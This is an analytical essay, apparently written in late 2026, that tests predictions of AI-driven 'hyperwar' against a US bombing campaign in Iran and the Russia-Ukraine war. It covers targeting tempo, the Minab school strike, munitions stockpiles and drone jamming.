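In an exercise before the war, 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps using Maven matched the output of a 2003 targeting cell of about 2,000. This is the most famous evidence for Maven, but the 2003 cell was working during a real invasion. Matching its output is easier in an exercise, where nobody is shelling the headquarters and a wrong target kills no one. The 20 also relied on people outside the room. Albergotti's sources describe thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists before any fighting starts. The 2003 cell had such help too, so the reduction in the cell's size may well be real, but the exercise doesn't show that 20 people can do all the targeting for a war.

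Strikes did not increase a hundredfold either. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and Cooper described the operation as nearly "double the scale" of the "shock and awe" assault on Iraq, as Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports. An air force also needs aircraft, crews and munitions, and making planners 100 times as productive does not provide more of them.

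### The pace of the campaign

By March 11, American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 in 38 days. The table shows the average pace and how long a single officer, reviewing targets one at a time, day and night, could have spent on each.

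| Period | Targets | Per day | Time for each, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| First 11 days | 5,500 | 500 | 2.9 minutes |
| Remaining 27 days | 7,500 | 278 | 5.2 minutes |
| All 38 days | 13,000 | 342 | 4.2 minutes |

Strikes came by far the fastest on the first day, which probably depended least on quick decisions. Planners had time to prepare it before the war, and they had good reason to hit as much as possible before Iran could move or hide targets. After that, staff had to find new targets and check what the earlier strikes had done, and the pace fell.

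Cooper said in March that AI could turn hours or days into seconds. He was describing software that sifts large amounts of data, and he didn't name the systems or the processes. Cutting a search from a day to ten seconds would help a staff greatly, but by Amdahl's law the whole kill chain speeds up much less than the search does, because the other steps still take time.

### Eighty-six seconds per target

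A headquarters divides its targets among several officers, so each target can get more than 86 seconds of review. If 50 reviewers were on duty at any moment, a number chosen only for illustration, each target on the first day could have had 72 minutes of one person's attention.

Much of the review also happens before the bombing starts. Albergotti's sources say that Central Command keeps a list of targets that the United States has compiled over decades, and that military lawyers examine it. Normally, people review each planned target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If 50 reviewers were working at any given time throughout those 48 hours, each of the first 1,000 targets could get 2.4 hours of one reviewer's time.

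The averages could also overstate the time spent reviewing each target. If the staff considered five possible targets for each one they struck, they had only a fifth as much time for each. Even a reviewer who has an hour may spend only 20 seconds on a target, as Israeli officers reportedly did in Gaza. The table therefore measures only how fast the strikes came. To learn how long the reviews took, an investigator would need the number of reviewers, the number of targets they rejected and the times in their logs.

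In Noema in August 2026, defense analyst John Arquilla calculated how much time each target would get if they were approved one at a time. Using an average of about 500 targets a day for the opening weeks, he got just under three minutes each, "in theory," which he called a terrible rush for the person who has to approve the strike. His daily figure matches Cooper's count for the first 11 days but is too high for the whole campaign.

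Arquilla also describes a military goal of hitting 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave under four seconds for each. The XVIII Airborne Corps' goal of 1,000 *decisions* an hour was milder, since some could be decisions not to fire.

His wider complaint, that the US Air Force is obsessed with tempo, doesn't depend on this arithmetic. He links this obsession to air strikes that hit nearly two dozen more schools and 10 hospitals. But a slower campaign with the same 13,000 targets and records just as old might have hit many of the same buildings. Blaming tempo would require evidence that officers skipped checks they would otherwise have made.

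### Warnings in two or three seconds

The most convincing gain in speed was in warning aircrews of Iranian threats, not in choosing targets. In May, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators about a tool that does this. It gets the intelligence to a cockpit or a drone's control station in two or three seconds, where people had needed 20 to 30 minutes, according to *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026).

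The intelligence started out as Top Secret, and before AI, people had to handle every step of getting it to the crews. In the first days of the war, a small team set up "bots" that converted it to the lower Secret level and passed it on, while people moved "on the loop." The old process took 20 to 30 minutes. In that time a Reaper drone flying at 200 miles an hour covers 67 to 100 miles, easily enough to bring it within range of a missile battery its crew didn't know about. The new process takes three seconds, in which the drone covers less than 300 yards.

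Conley said the data indicated that the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft" in 60 days. This is hard to check, because nobody can count the aircraft that Iran would otherwise have shot down. But the mechanism is simple and the saving is large, so the tool probably helped.

This case fits the first two claims of the hyperwar thesis well. People were the slowest step, software was 400 to 900 times as fast, and the military delegated the work within days. The work was also fairly safe to delegate, because a false warning usually just sends a crew on a detour, though software that included the wrong detail could expose a secret source. Even an air force that automated every warning of this kind would be far from letting software choose what to bomb.

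### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a death toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168, including more than 100 children under 12.

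The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. According to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had a colorful website, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

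The evidence that American forces carried out the strike is very strong. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting nearby buildings while smoke rises in the background. President Donald Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks too, but no US official has produced evidence of this. Other US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organizations. One told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

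A stray missile is an unlikely explanation. Reuters counted signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 meters, and satellite images in NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) suggest a precision strike on the whole complex. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had deliberately aimed at the school building (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026).

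The mission found that the Americans were reckless, not that they knew the building was a school. It said that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

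Outdated data is the best-supported explanation for the mistake, though the Pentagon has not confirmed it. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that old targeting data may have caused it. The satellite history is consistent with this, because a record from before the wall went up would have shown a building inside a naval base. The UN mission cited civil society organizations that thought the most likely cause was verification failures, including reliance on outdated intelligence.

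A more specific allegation comes only third-hand, from *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026), an internet forum post that reproduces a summary by the Russian state outlet RT of a Bloomberg report. According to that summary, an American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site was a school and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the Pentagon uses to prepare its strikes, so the correction never reached commanders.

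If this is true, someone had corrected the mistake almost seven years before the strike. O'Connor mentions media reports of "ignored warnings," but in this account the people who planned the strike never received the warning, so the failure would be purely one of data friction.

AI's role is the most doubtful part of the story. O'Connor cites reports of over-reliance on it, and Arquilla writes that people blamed its use of old data. Albergotti's sources instead blame the people who built the target list. They say Central Command would have chosen a fixed site like this one in advance, and that the military designed its AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Officials also told the New York Times that the strike was "human error," regardless of how the site got onto the list.

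Albergotti's account seems the more likely one, but it isn't proof. His sources mostly described how the military normally works, and some may have wanted to protect a program they believed in. Nobody has publicly shown whether Maven proposed the school as a target or whether Claude summarized a file on it.

Weak image recognition would not explain the strike, because a program could recognize a building perfectly without any indication that children were inside. In Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. The system has changed a great deal since then.

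Albergotti suggests that AI would probably have avoided the error, since an internet search could have turned up the school. A model with access to the web and recent satellite images might well have flagged the building in seconds, but one limited to the official database would have repeated the database's mistake.

Arquilla blames the rush, and he is right that rechecking the site would have taken very little time. At 15 minutes per target, comparing old and new images of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 250 hours. Fifty reviewers could have done this in five hours before the war began, without losing surprise. But this also weakens his explanation, because the school had been separate from the base for about a decade and the planners had years to notice. The pace of 86 seconds per target on February 28 had little to do with why they missed it.

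Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged." He thinks AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up these errors, and that the most important safeguard is checking the result afterwards.

The Pentagon opened its own investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the school strike, but the military delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by November 26. Its records could show whether software had any part in selecting the school.

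### Thirteen thousand targets and an unfinished war

Central Command has a reasonable case that the campaign worked. Cooper said the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first days. By March 10, drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent, according to General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Iran may have been saving some weapons for a longer war, but thousands of strikes on launch sites, command posts and air defenses very likely contributed to the decline.

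According to O'Connor, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November, as well as the few oil tankers that risked the effectively blockaded Strait of Hormuz. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had died in the first day's strikes, and his son had succeeded him. In June, Turse (2026) had argued in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. Trump acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to his party's defeats in the November midterm elections.

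Cooper's statement can be accurate even if the war is going badly for the United States. A country that fires a tenth as many missiles as before has lost military power, but it may still be able to keep tankers out of a narrow strait, because shipowners will stay away even if only an occasional missile gets through.

The Americans also began to run short of targets, and software that can process a target in seconds doesn't help once no worthwhile ones are left. On March 11, Trump reportedly said that there was "practically nothing left to target." American forces then struck some 7,500 more targets, so either he was exaggerating or the staff found new ones. In July, Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets had been "mostly exhausted," according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor.

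This problem is older than AI. O'Connor recalls similar remarks by Curtis LeMay, an Air Force general, about Korea and by Donald Rumsfeld, then the defense secretary, about Afghanistan. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory." He thinks a focus on the number of targets struck distracted from what the strikes were supposed to achieve, much like the "blind target servicing" that the U.S. Air Force warns its staff about.

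Supporters of the hyperwar thesis can answer that no targeting system promises a political settlement. They might add that without AI, the United States would have lost more aircraft and Iran would have fired more missiles. The warning tool makes the first claim plausible. Testing the second would require knowing how many launchers American forces caught only because they were faster, and Central Command has given only totals.

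Allen and Husain's prediction for the strategic level fits the war less well. They expected better data and faster analysis to let a commander act before the enemy could respond. Cooper made almost the same claim in March, when he said that AI helped leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react." That may often have been true of single strikes. But Iran didn't have to react within minutes to keep tankers out of the strait, and it was still keeping them out more than seven months after the 38-day campaign ended.

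## Munitions, supply and attrition as limits on tempo

Software can propose a thousand targets in a day, but every strike uses up a weapon, and some of the best weapons take years to make. A force can use weapons faster than its factories replace them until its stockpile runs out. After that, it can strike only as often as new weapons arrive, however fast its officers or computers decide.

### The smallest of three rates

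If each strike takes one weapon, a simple formula gives the rate that a force can keep up for a whole war:

sustained strike rate = the smallest of (decisions per day, launches per day, stock ÷ days of war + daily production)

Suppose a force has 1,000 missiles, receives ten more each day and can launch at most 80 a day. Its staff approve 50 strikes a day, so it uses 40 more missiles a day than it receives and runs out after 25 days. If new software doubles approvals to 100 a day, the force can still launch only 80 missiles a day, and the stock runs out after about 14 days. Once the stock is gone, the force can make only ten strikes a day, with or without the software.

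| Length of war | Total strikes, 50 approvals a day | Total strikes, 100 approvals a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 500 | 800 |
| 20 days | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 30 days | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 60 days | 1,600 | 1,600 |

In a 30-day war, doubling the speed of decisions adds no strikes and only moves some from the second half of the month to the first. That may still be useful, since destroying an airfield on the second day does more good than destroying it on the 25th. But the faster force then has almost no munitions left to respond to a surprise in the third week.

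A country can often use only part of the stock it owns, partly because weapons may be in the wrong place. *Last Rounds?*, an April 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that an American destroyer or cruiser typically carries between 10 and 61 Tomahawk cruise missiles. Ships cannot yet reload these at sea. A destroyer that carried 50 Tomahawks and fired one every two minutes would run out in under two hours and then have to sail to a port. Governments also hold weapons back for other wars, so a president may consider the stock exhausted while hundreds of missiles remain.

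### What the Iran campaign used up

The size of the American stockpile is secret, so CSIS estimates it from budget documents, official statements and reports of what the military has fired. The table gives its estimates for Patriot interceptors (which stop aircraft and missiles), THAAD interceptors (which stop ballistic missiles at higher altitudes) and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The figures for the 39 days of bombing come from *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Those for November come from NEWSru.co.il's *CSIS* (2026), which covers the think tank's latest update. In September, *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (Scribner, 2026) reported CSIS's recovery dates.

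| Weapon | Prewar stock | Used in 39 days | Used by November | Back to prewar level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | about 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | about two thirds | mid-2029 |
| THAAD | about 360 | 190–290 | about half | mid- to late 2029 |
| Tomahawk | about 3,100 | at least 1,000 | about a third | late 2030 to early 2031 |

The THAAD figures are the least certain. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that by late July CSIS had raised its estimate of the prewar stock to 452 interceptors and thought 234 to 278 remained. Other reports put the share used at nearly 80 percent. The top of CSIS's April range, 290 used out of 360, is also about 80 percent, so part of the disagreement may come from the earlier, lower estimate of the prewar stock.

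Interceptor production was far too slow to keep up with use. The United States fired between 27 and 37 Patriots a day during the bombing, while Lockheed Martin was making about 600 a year, or 1.6 a day. Roughly half of those go to allies. The company plans to make 2,000 a year by 2030, but even at that rate, the campaign would have used Patriots about five to seven times as fast as the factory made them. The military had received no new THAAD interceptors since August 2023.

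A government can do little about this once a war has started. CSIS estimates that in recent years the first missiles from a new order have taken 36 months or more to arrive, and the rest of the batch another 12 months. Including the time Congress needs to approve the money, the process takes over four years. In a war that lasts weeks, the daily production in the formula therefore depends on orders placed years earlier. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government, found in November that the Pentagon still had no overall plan linking production to what it needs. The GAO also reported that the military services often buy munitions in ways that are "reactive to global events," according to Al-Monitor's *Pentagon lacks unified plan to rebuild stockpiles drained by Iran war* (2026).

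### The weapons that are not short

The United States still has plenty of most other munitions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* describes a shortage only of interceptors and long-range strike weapons. The war has not depleted stocks of artillery shells, mortars and ordinary bombs. According to CSIS, inventories of guided bombs, air-to-air missiles and the short-range missiles that helicopters and drones carry are also acceptable.

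Cheaper weapons can often do the same job as long-range missiles. A 1,000-pound bomb with a guidance kit costs less than $100,000, while a JASSM, a stealthy cruise missile that delivers the same payload from far away, costs $2.6 million. American forces began switching to cheaper weapons on the fifth day of the war, after damaging Iran's air defenses. By the 14th day, long-range weapons made up less than 1 percent of what they used. So the shortage of cruise missiles didn't stop the United States from hitting 13,000 targets, and an estimate of the campaign's length based on the Tomahawk stock alone would have been badly wrong.

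Stocks of one scarce weapon should also recover quickly. By early August, the U.S. Army had used virtually all its Precision Strike Missiles, a new type fired from trucks and tracked launchers. But it had ordered 964 of them between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, according to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026), and CSIS expected the stock to return to its small prewar level by late 2026.

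Switching to bombs requires control of the sky, because the aircraft have to fly much closer to their targets. CSIS doubts that the United States could achieve this against China, whose air defenses would take far longer to wear down. U.S. forces might therefore need long-range missiles for months instead of days. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* also warns that a war with a comparable navy would rapidly use up long-range anti-ship missiles, stocks of which the Iran war barely reduced. This is a problem for the hyperwar thesis, because advocates such as James Lacey have a war over Taiwan in mind. Fast decisions would be more valuable against an enemy that strong than they were against Iran, but U.S. forces would also run out of their best weapons sooner.

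### When the enemy sets the pace

A defender can't choose how often to fire. Iran launched about 125 ballistic missiles a day in the first four days. If Iran had kept up that rate and American crews had fired two interceptors at each missile, the estimated 2,690 Patriot and THAAD interceptors in the prewar stock would have lasted less than 11 days. In reality, Israel, the Gulf states and American ships did some of the shooting, and Iran's launches soon fell steeply.

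Fast targeting may have saved interceptors, because once American aircraft destroy a launcher, the defenders no longer need interceptors for the missiles it would have fired. Striking sooner could therefore make a stockpile last longer, though nobody knows how much of the fall in launches to credit to the bombing.

Quick decisions can also save interceptors during an attack. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting. A crew that fires two at once at each incoming missile stops 96 percent of them. Firing one, checking the result and firing again only after a miss stops the same share but uses an average of 1.2 interceptors per missile instead of two, so a stock of 800 would cover about 667 missiles instead of 400. This works only if there is time for a second shot, and software that assesses the first shot within a second or two would make that possible more often.

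Without that time, a defender with few interceptors must choose between running out and letting more missiles through. In the same example, firing only one interceptor at each of 100 missiles would let 20 through instead of four. Park warned in July, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, that smaller stocks might force the United States and its partners to take more such risks.

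### The attacks that Trump put off

In July 2026, the shortage of interceptors reportedly helped prevent an American attack. The April ceasefire had broken down, and the two countries had been exchanging fire for weeks. According to JINSA's *Arsenal of Procrastination*, an official told The Washington Post on July 20 that the United States was planning for a wider war but did not have enough munitions to "safely sustain operations."

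On Friday, July 24, the military was ready to launch an intensive series of strikes that could have lasted up to two weeks, but President Trump put them off. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by Israel National News, reported that officials gave two reasons: an effort to revive diplomacy over the Strait of Hormuz and a debate about shrinking stocks of Patriots and other air defense weapons. Officials who spoke to The New York Times put more weight on the stocks, The Jerusalem Post reported. An Iranian missile had recently got through American defenses in Jordan and killed three soldiers. General Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reportedly said a return to full-scale war was doable but would severely reduce the missiles available in the Middle East.

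About a week later, Trump decided against another attack on Iran, which he had called "the biggest attack since World War II." He said that Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had urged him to hold off, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says new talks are ‘last chance’ for Iran to forge deal* (2026). Goff (2026), in *Did shortage of interceptor missiles stop US strike on Iran?*, cited reports that the real reason was a shortage of interceptor missiles. The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, denied one such report, writing, "This literally never happened," according to The Jerusalem Post.

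The administration denied that there was a shortage. Trump told The Wall Street Journal that the country had "far more than we need" (Washington Examiner, *Trump hits pause on Iran war, amid reports of depleted US munitions*, 2026). Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said that the military had everything it needed to carry out the president's orders (ABC News, *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates*, 2026). In September, Trump called the reports "actually treasonous" and claimed "virtually unlimited amounts of Mid to High Grade Ammunition."

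Trump's claim may be roughly true of guided bombs, but it is very hard to reconcile with the estimates for interceptors. A US official told ABC News that CSIS's figures roughly matched actual use. The explanation about the Gulf allies and the reports could both be true. Iran would probably have retaliated against those countries, which rely on the same kinds of interceptors, so they had good reason to worry about the stocks too.

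The shortage probably didn't make either attack impossible. CSIS maintained throughout that the United States had enough munitions for any plausible war with Iran, and the officials who described the July decision also mentioned diplomacy. More likely, the shortage meant that an attack would have exposed more soldiers to missiles and left fewer weapons for a war with China. If so, the United States delayed a major operation for reasons unrelated to how quickly its staff could find targets. Maven could have produced a better target list in minutes without relieving the shortage of Patriots.

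### Cheap weapons in large numbers

An army can raise the limit that supply places on its tempo by buying weapons that factories can make by the thousand. The United States copied Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone to produce LUCAS, which costs about $35,000 and flies roughly 500 miles. The military could buy 74 LUCAS drones for the price of one JASSM cruise missile. Their 40-pound warheads would total 2,960 pounds, nearly three times the JASSM's payload, but they could not destroy a bunker that requires a single large explosion. American forces used some LUCAS drones against Iran but had too few to match the salvos that Iran and Russia can launch.

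In early 2024, NATO officials estimated that Russia was making about 3 million artillery shells a year, while the United States and Europe together could make about 1.2 million a year for Ukraine. North Korea has sent Russia millions more. The gap later narrowed, and in November 2025 NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that Russia no longer made more ammunition than all the allies combined.

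Drone production grew even faster. Ukraine's defense ministry bought more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones (small craft that a pilot steers through a video link) in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. President Vladimir Putin said that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones of all types in 2024. Governments at war have reasons to exaggerate such figures, and Ukraine may not have received all the drones it planned to buy. But even half the planned number would average over 6,000 drones a day. The full number would average about 12,300 a day, close to the 13,000 targets the United States struck in its entire 39-day campaign.

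With 12,000 weapons arriving each day, supply may no longer be the smallest of the three rates, and the people who find targets and fly the drones may become the limit. Cheap production therefore supports the hyperwar thesis, because an army with plenty of ammunition gains more from faster decisions than one that is rationing it. The army could still use human pilots, however. If each flight took a crew one hour, including preparation, 12,000 flights a day would occupy about 1,500 crews working eight-hour shifts. An army of several hundred thousand could train that many, though it would also have to replace the crews it lost.

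Small drones can't solve every shortage. CSIS notes that first-person-view drones have a range of only about 20 miles, which was too short to strike Iran from ships and distant bases. They also can't stop a ballistic missile. But they make a defender's shortage worse, since an enemy can send a $50,000 drone against a country whose interceptors cost millions. American forces rarely used Patriots against drones in the Iran war, but they sometimes fired air-to-air missiles that cost about $1 million each because they had too few cheap interceptors.

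Even simple weapons can be hard to make in large numbers. The U.S. Army has struggled to expand its production of 155 mm howitzer shells. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that by mid-2025 the army was considering taking a factory project away from General Dynamics, partly because equipment did not meet the contract's technical requirements. The army stopped work on the project that August, initially for 90 days, and later extended the stoppage until April 30, 2026. This brought the stoppage to more than eight months, about six times as long as the bombing campaign in Iran.

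### Do robots make supply simpler?

Allen and Husain's prediction of simpler logistics holds up well for medical care. Unlike a wounded soldier, a damaged drone doesn't need evacuation to a hospital or decades of care afterwards, and that difference alone could justify much more supply work for an army.

Replacing drone crews with software would leave most of the supply load in place. Suppose a crew of four flies 20 one-way drones a day. At about six kilograms of food and water per person, the crew needs 24 kilograms a day. At three kilograms each, including battery and warhead, the drones weigh 60 kilograms. Replacing the whole crew would therefore cut the daily load by less than a third. Moving the pilots farther back would not reduce the amount of food the army needs.

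The larger saving comes from replacing artillery. A 155 mm shell weighs about 43 kilograms, so those 20 drones weigh less than two shells. A battery might fire dozens of shells to destroy one truck that a single drone could hit. Shells carry far more explosive and can fly through fog and jamming. But an army that can use drones for part of the work needs fewer truckloads of ammunition, whether or not a person is flying the drones.

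Drones require supplies that riflemen don't. Units need generators and fuel near the front to charge batteries, which drain faster in cold weather. Propellers, cameras and antennas break. When the enemy jams one radio frequency, technicians have to refit drones for another, and finished drones can become useless before anyone has flown them. Both Russia and Ukraine also depend heavily on Chinese factories for motors, batteries and electronics, so a decision in Beijing could slow either army.

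Losses matter most. If an army flies 100 missions a day with reusable drones that survive ten missions each on average, it needs ten new drones a day. If better defenses cut the average to four, it needs 25 a day to fly the same number of missions. One-way drones are used up like ammunition, one per mission. Supply officers who once planned meals and hospital beds would have to plan for a steady flow of drones whose design keeps changing.

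Expensive automated systems have a different weakness, because a force may own very few of their essential parts. A THAAD battery has six launchers and one large radar, and the United States had received only 13 of those radars by April 2026. Losing its radar could leave a battery's 48 loaded interceptors without targeting data. Building a replacement would take much longer than training a new gunner.

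A robotic force needs less medical care than a human one and may need less transport, but it depends far more on factories. Allen and Husain treated ammunition as one of its few remaining needs. Judging by the Iran war, the need for ammunition alone can constrain even the strongest air force in the world.

### Wars too short to empty the stock

Supporters of the hyperwar thesis can reply that a fast enough war would end before these limits mattered. In the example with 1,000 missiles, the faster force could make 60 percent more strikes in any war that lasted less than two weeks. If the extra strikes defeated the enemy in that time, the faster force's missile supply in the third week would not matter.

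Some wars have gone this way. In June 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the first morning and won the war in six days. The American raid on Venezuela in January 2026 used several dozen JASSMs. *Munitions Used vs. Iran Will Take Years to Replace*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, puts the stock before the Iran war at roughly 4,400. In these cases the attacker either wrecked the enemy's main means of fighting back at the start or had a goal it could achieve in a single operation.

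Speed helps less without such a result. In October 1973, Egypt, Syria and Israel used up weapons so fast that the Soviet Union and the United States were both flying in supplies by the ninth day. The war lasted less than three weeks, but stocks had mattered long before it ended. In 2022, Russia expected to defeat Ukraine quickly and instead began a war that has lasted more than four years. The American bombing of Iran stopped after 39 days, a short campaign by most standards. But the two countries were exchanging fire again by July, and in November Trump was considering whether to resume the war, according to Park's *Munition Inventories* (2026).

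A short war can also leave too few munitions for the next one. American forces fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors during the Twelve-Day War between Israel and Iran in June 2025. At a production rate of 96 a year, replacing them would have taken about 19 months, but the next war with Iran began eight months later.

The American stockpile was so small partly because planners expected short wars. According to CSIS, after the Cold War they prepared for two limited regional wars, probably against Iraq and North Korea, that they assumed would be relatively short. They bought fewer munitions, saw spare factory capacity as waste, and let the arms industry shrink from 51 main aerospace and defense contractors to five. An army that relies on hyperwar to keep its wars short would be making the same assumption.

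The enemy can try to make that bet fail. A defender who thinks the attacker has two weeks of missiles has good reason to hide its best launchers until the third week. The Council on Foreign Relations worries that a rival might plan to exhaust American stocks as Iran has. Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won’t undercut deterrence of China* calls it highly unlikely that the shortages will lead to a great-power war. That is plausible, since China would have many other things to fear. But once such a war had begun, holding out would be an obvious strategy. In the example, the slower force would still be launching 50 missiles a day on day 20, when the faster one was down to ten.

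## What the Russia-Ukraine war shows

Russia and Ukraine have had nearly five years to learn how useful faster strikes are against an enemy that can strike back. Drones, digital maps and fire-control software now let both armies hit some targets within minutes of seeing them. Their war offers a test of four predictions of the hyperwar thesis.

| Prediction | Score in December 2026 | Main evidence |
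|---|---|---|
| Kill chains get shorter | Correct | The quickest strikes take two or three minutes |
| People make fewer decisions | Partly correct | Software steers some drones at the end of their flight, but people still choose the targets |
| Campaigns get faster | Wrong so far | By Ukraine's count, Russia's gains in 2026 average 1.5 kilometers along the front |
| The faster side wins | Unproven | Both armies became faster and neither has won |

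The war was still going on in early December 2026. The Trump administration was brokering a new round of talks. Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026) reports that the talks intensified the fighting, because each government was trying to convince Washington that it was winning. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026) reports that Russia had just struck Ukrainian cities in daylight three times in a row.

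### One strike through Delta and GIS Arta

Suppose a Ukrainian drone crew spots a Russian howitzer under a camouflage net. The crew marks it on Delta, a digital map that combines satellite images, radar, drone video and reports from frontline units. An officer watches the video, checks the map for Ukrainian troops nearby, and decides the gun is worth the shells. The request goes into GIS Arta, a program Ukrainians developed before the 2022 invasion using lessons from earlier fighting in the Donbas. GIS Arta passes it to the nearest available weapon, much as a taxi app finds a driver. The battery fires and drives away before the Russians can fire back, and the drone crew reports where the shells landed.

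Published figures for the time saved are large but rough. A defense magazine's article, *UKRAINE CONFLICT*, repeats reports that GIS Arta cut some response times from 20 minutes to under a minute, but cautions that the effect varies. Low (2022) writes in a blog post that the time from request to firing fell from 20 minutes to 30 seconds. *Artillery in the Drone Age* (2026) is less specific, describing a reduction from hours to minutes.

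*Ukraine's digital war tool*, a summary of a press report, says that Delta cut a delay of as much as 72 hours to about two minutes. Its headline describes this as the time between finding and striking a target, but the 72 hours was a worst case and covered only the time from detecting a target to passing the information on. Many strikes before Delta must have taken much less than 72 hours.

A shell's flight time limits how short any of these times can get. RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine* gives 75 seconds for a 155 mm shell fired at a target 25 kilometers away. Russian targeting cycles take three minutes when the system works and up to 30 when it doesn't, and RUSI considers three minutes close to the physical limit. The one-minute figure for GIS Arta can therefore cover only the time before the gun fires. If it is right, the total time for a strike at that range fell from about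 21 minutes to a little over two, making it more than nine times as fast.

That is a large gain, and it did not remove anyone from the decision. In the example, the officer still decides to attack and the battery still accepts the mission. The software saves time by finding a free gun and sending it the coordinates, which soldiers used to do by radio and telephone.

Low also claims that the US Army needed five minutes from call to firing in the Second World War, 15 in Vietnam and an hour by 2022, partly because of legal review and precautions against hitting friendly troops. A blog post is weak evidence for such a striking trend, but if it is even roughly right, an army with far better computers became slower partly because it chose to check more before firing.

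### Why drones began to steer themselves

The pressure to give machines more control came mainly from jamming. First-person-view (FPV) drones appeared at the front in 2023 in response to Ukraine's shortage of artillery shells, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine. Their pilots usually steer them by radio.

A jammer fills a drone's radio frequency with noise until the pilot loses the video feed or control of the drone, however quickly the pilot reacts. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends, so pilots often lose contact in the last seconds, when steering matters most.

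Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, flew with a Ukrainian FPV drone team for six months in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) reports that 43 percent of his team's sorties hit the intended target. The success rate was between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions the team had to turn down, for example because of bad weather or a faulty drone. Jamming was one of several causes of failure, and these figures cover one team in one sector.

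In 2024, Russia got around jamming with drones that unrolled a thin glass fiber behind them. Video and commands traveled along the fiber instead of through the air, so nobody could jam them from a distance. But the spool adds weight, and the fiber can snag or break. Ukraine was slow to copy the idea, partly because the spools are hard to make. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) describes winding machines that workers had to recalibrate for each new model, and power cuts that could ruin a whole batch.

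Cable drones then spread quickly. By late April 2026, Ukraine had delivered 92 percent as many as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). That pace would triple the yearly total. That month, StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reported that 32 percent of Ukraine's drones and 24 percent of Russia's used a cable. By September, cable drones made up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026).

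Both armies spent heavily on keeping a person in control of the drone until impact, which fits poorly with the hyperwar thesis. Connecting a drone to its pilot by cable doesn't make the pilot react faster, so it would not have helped if slow human reactions had been the main problem.

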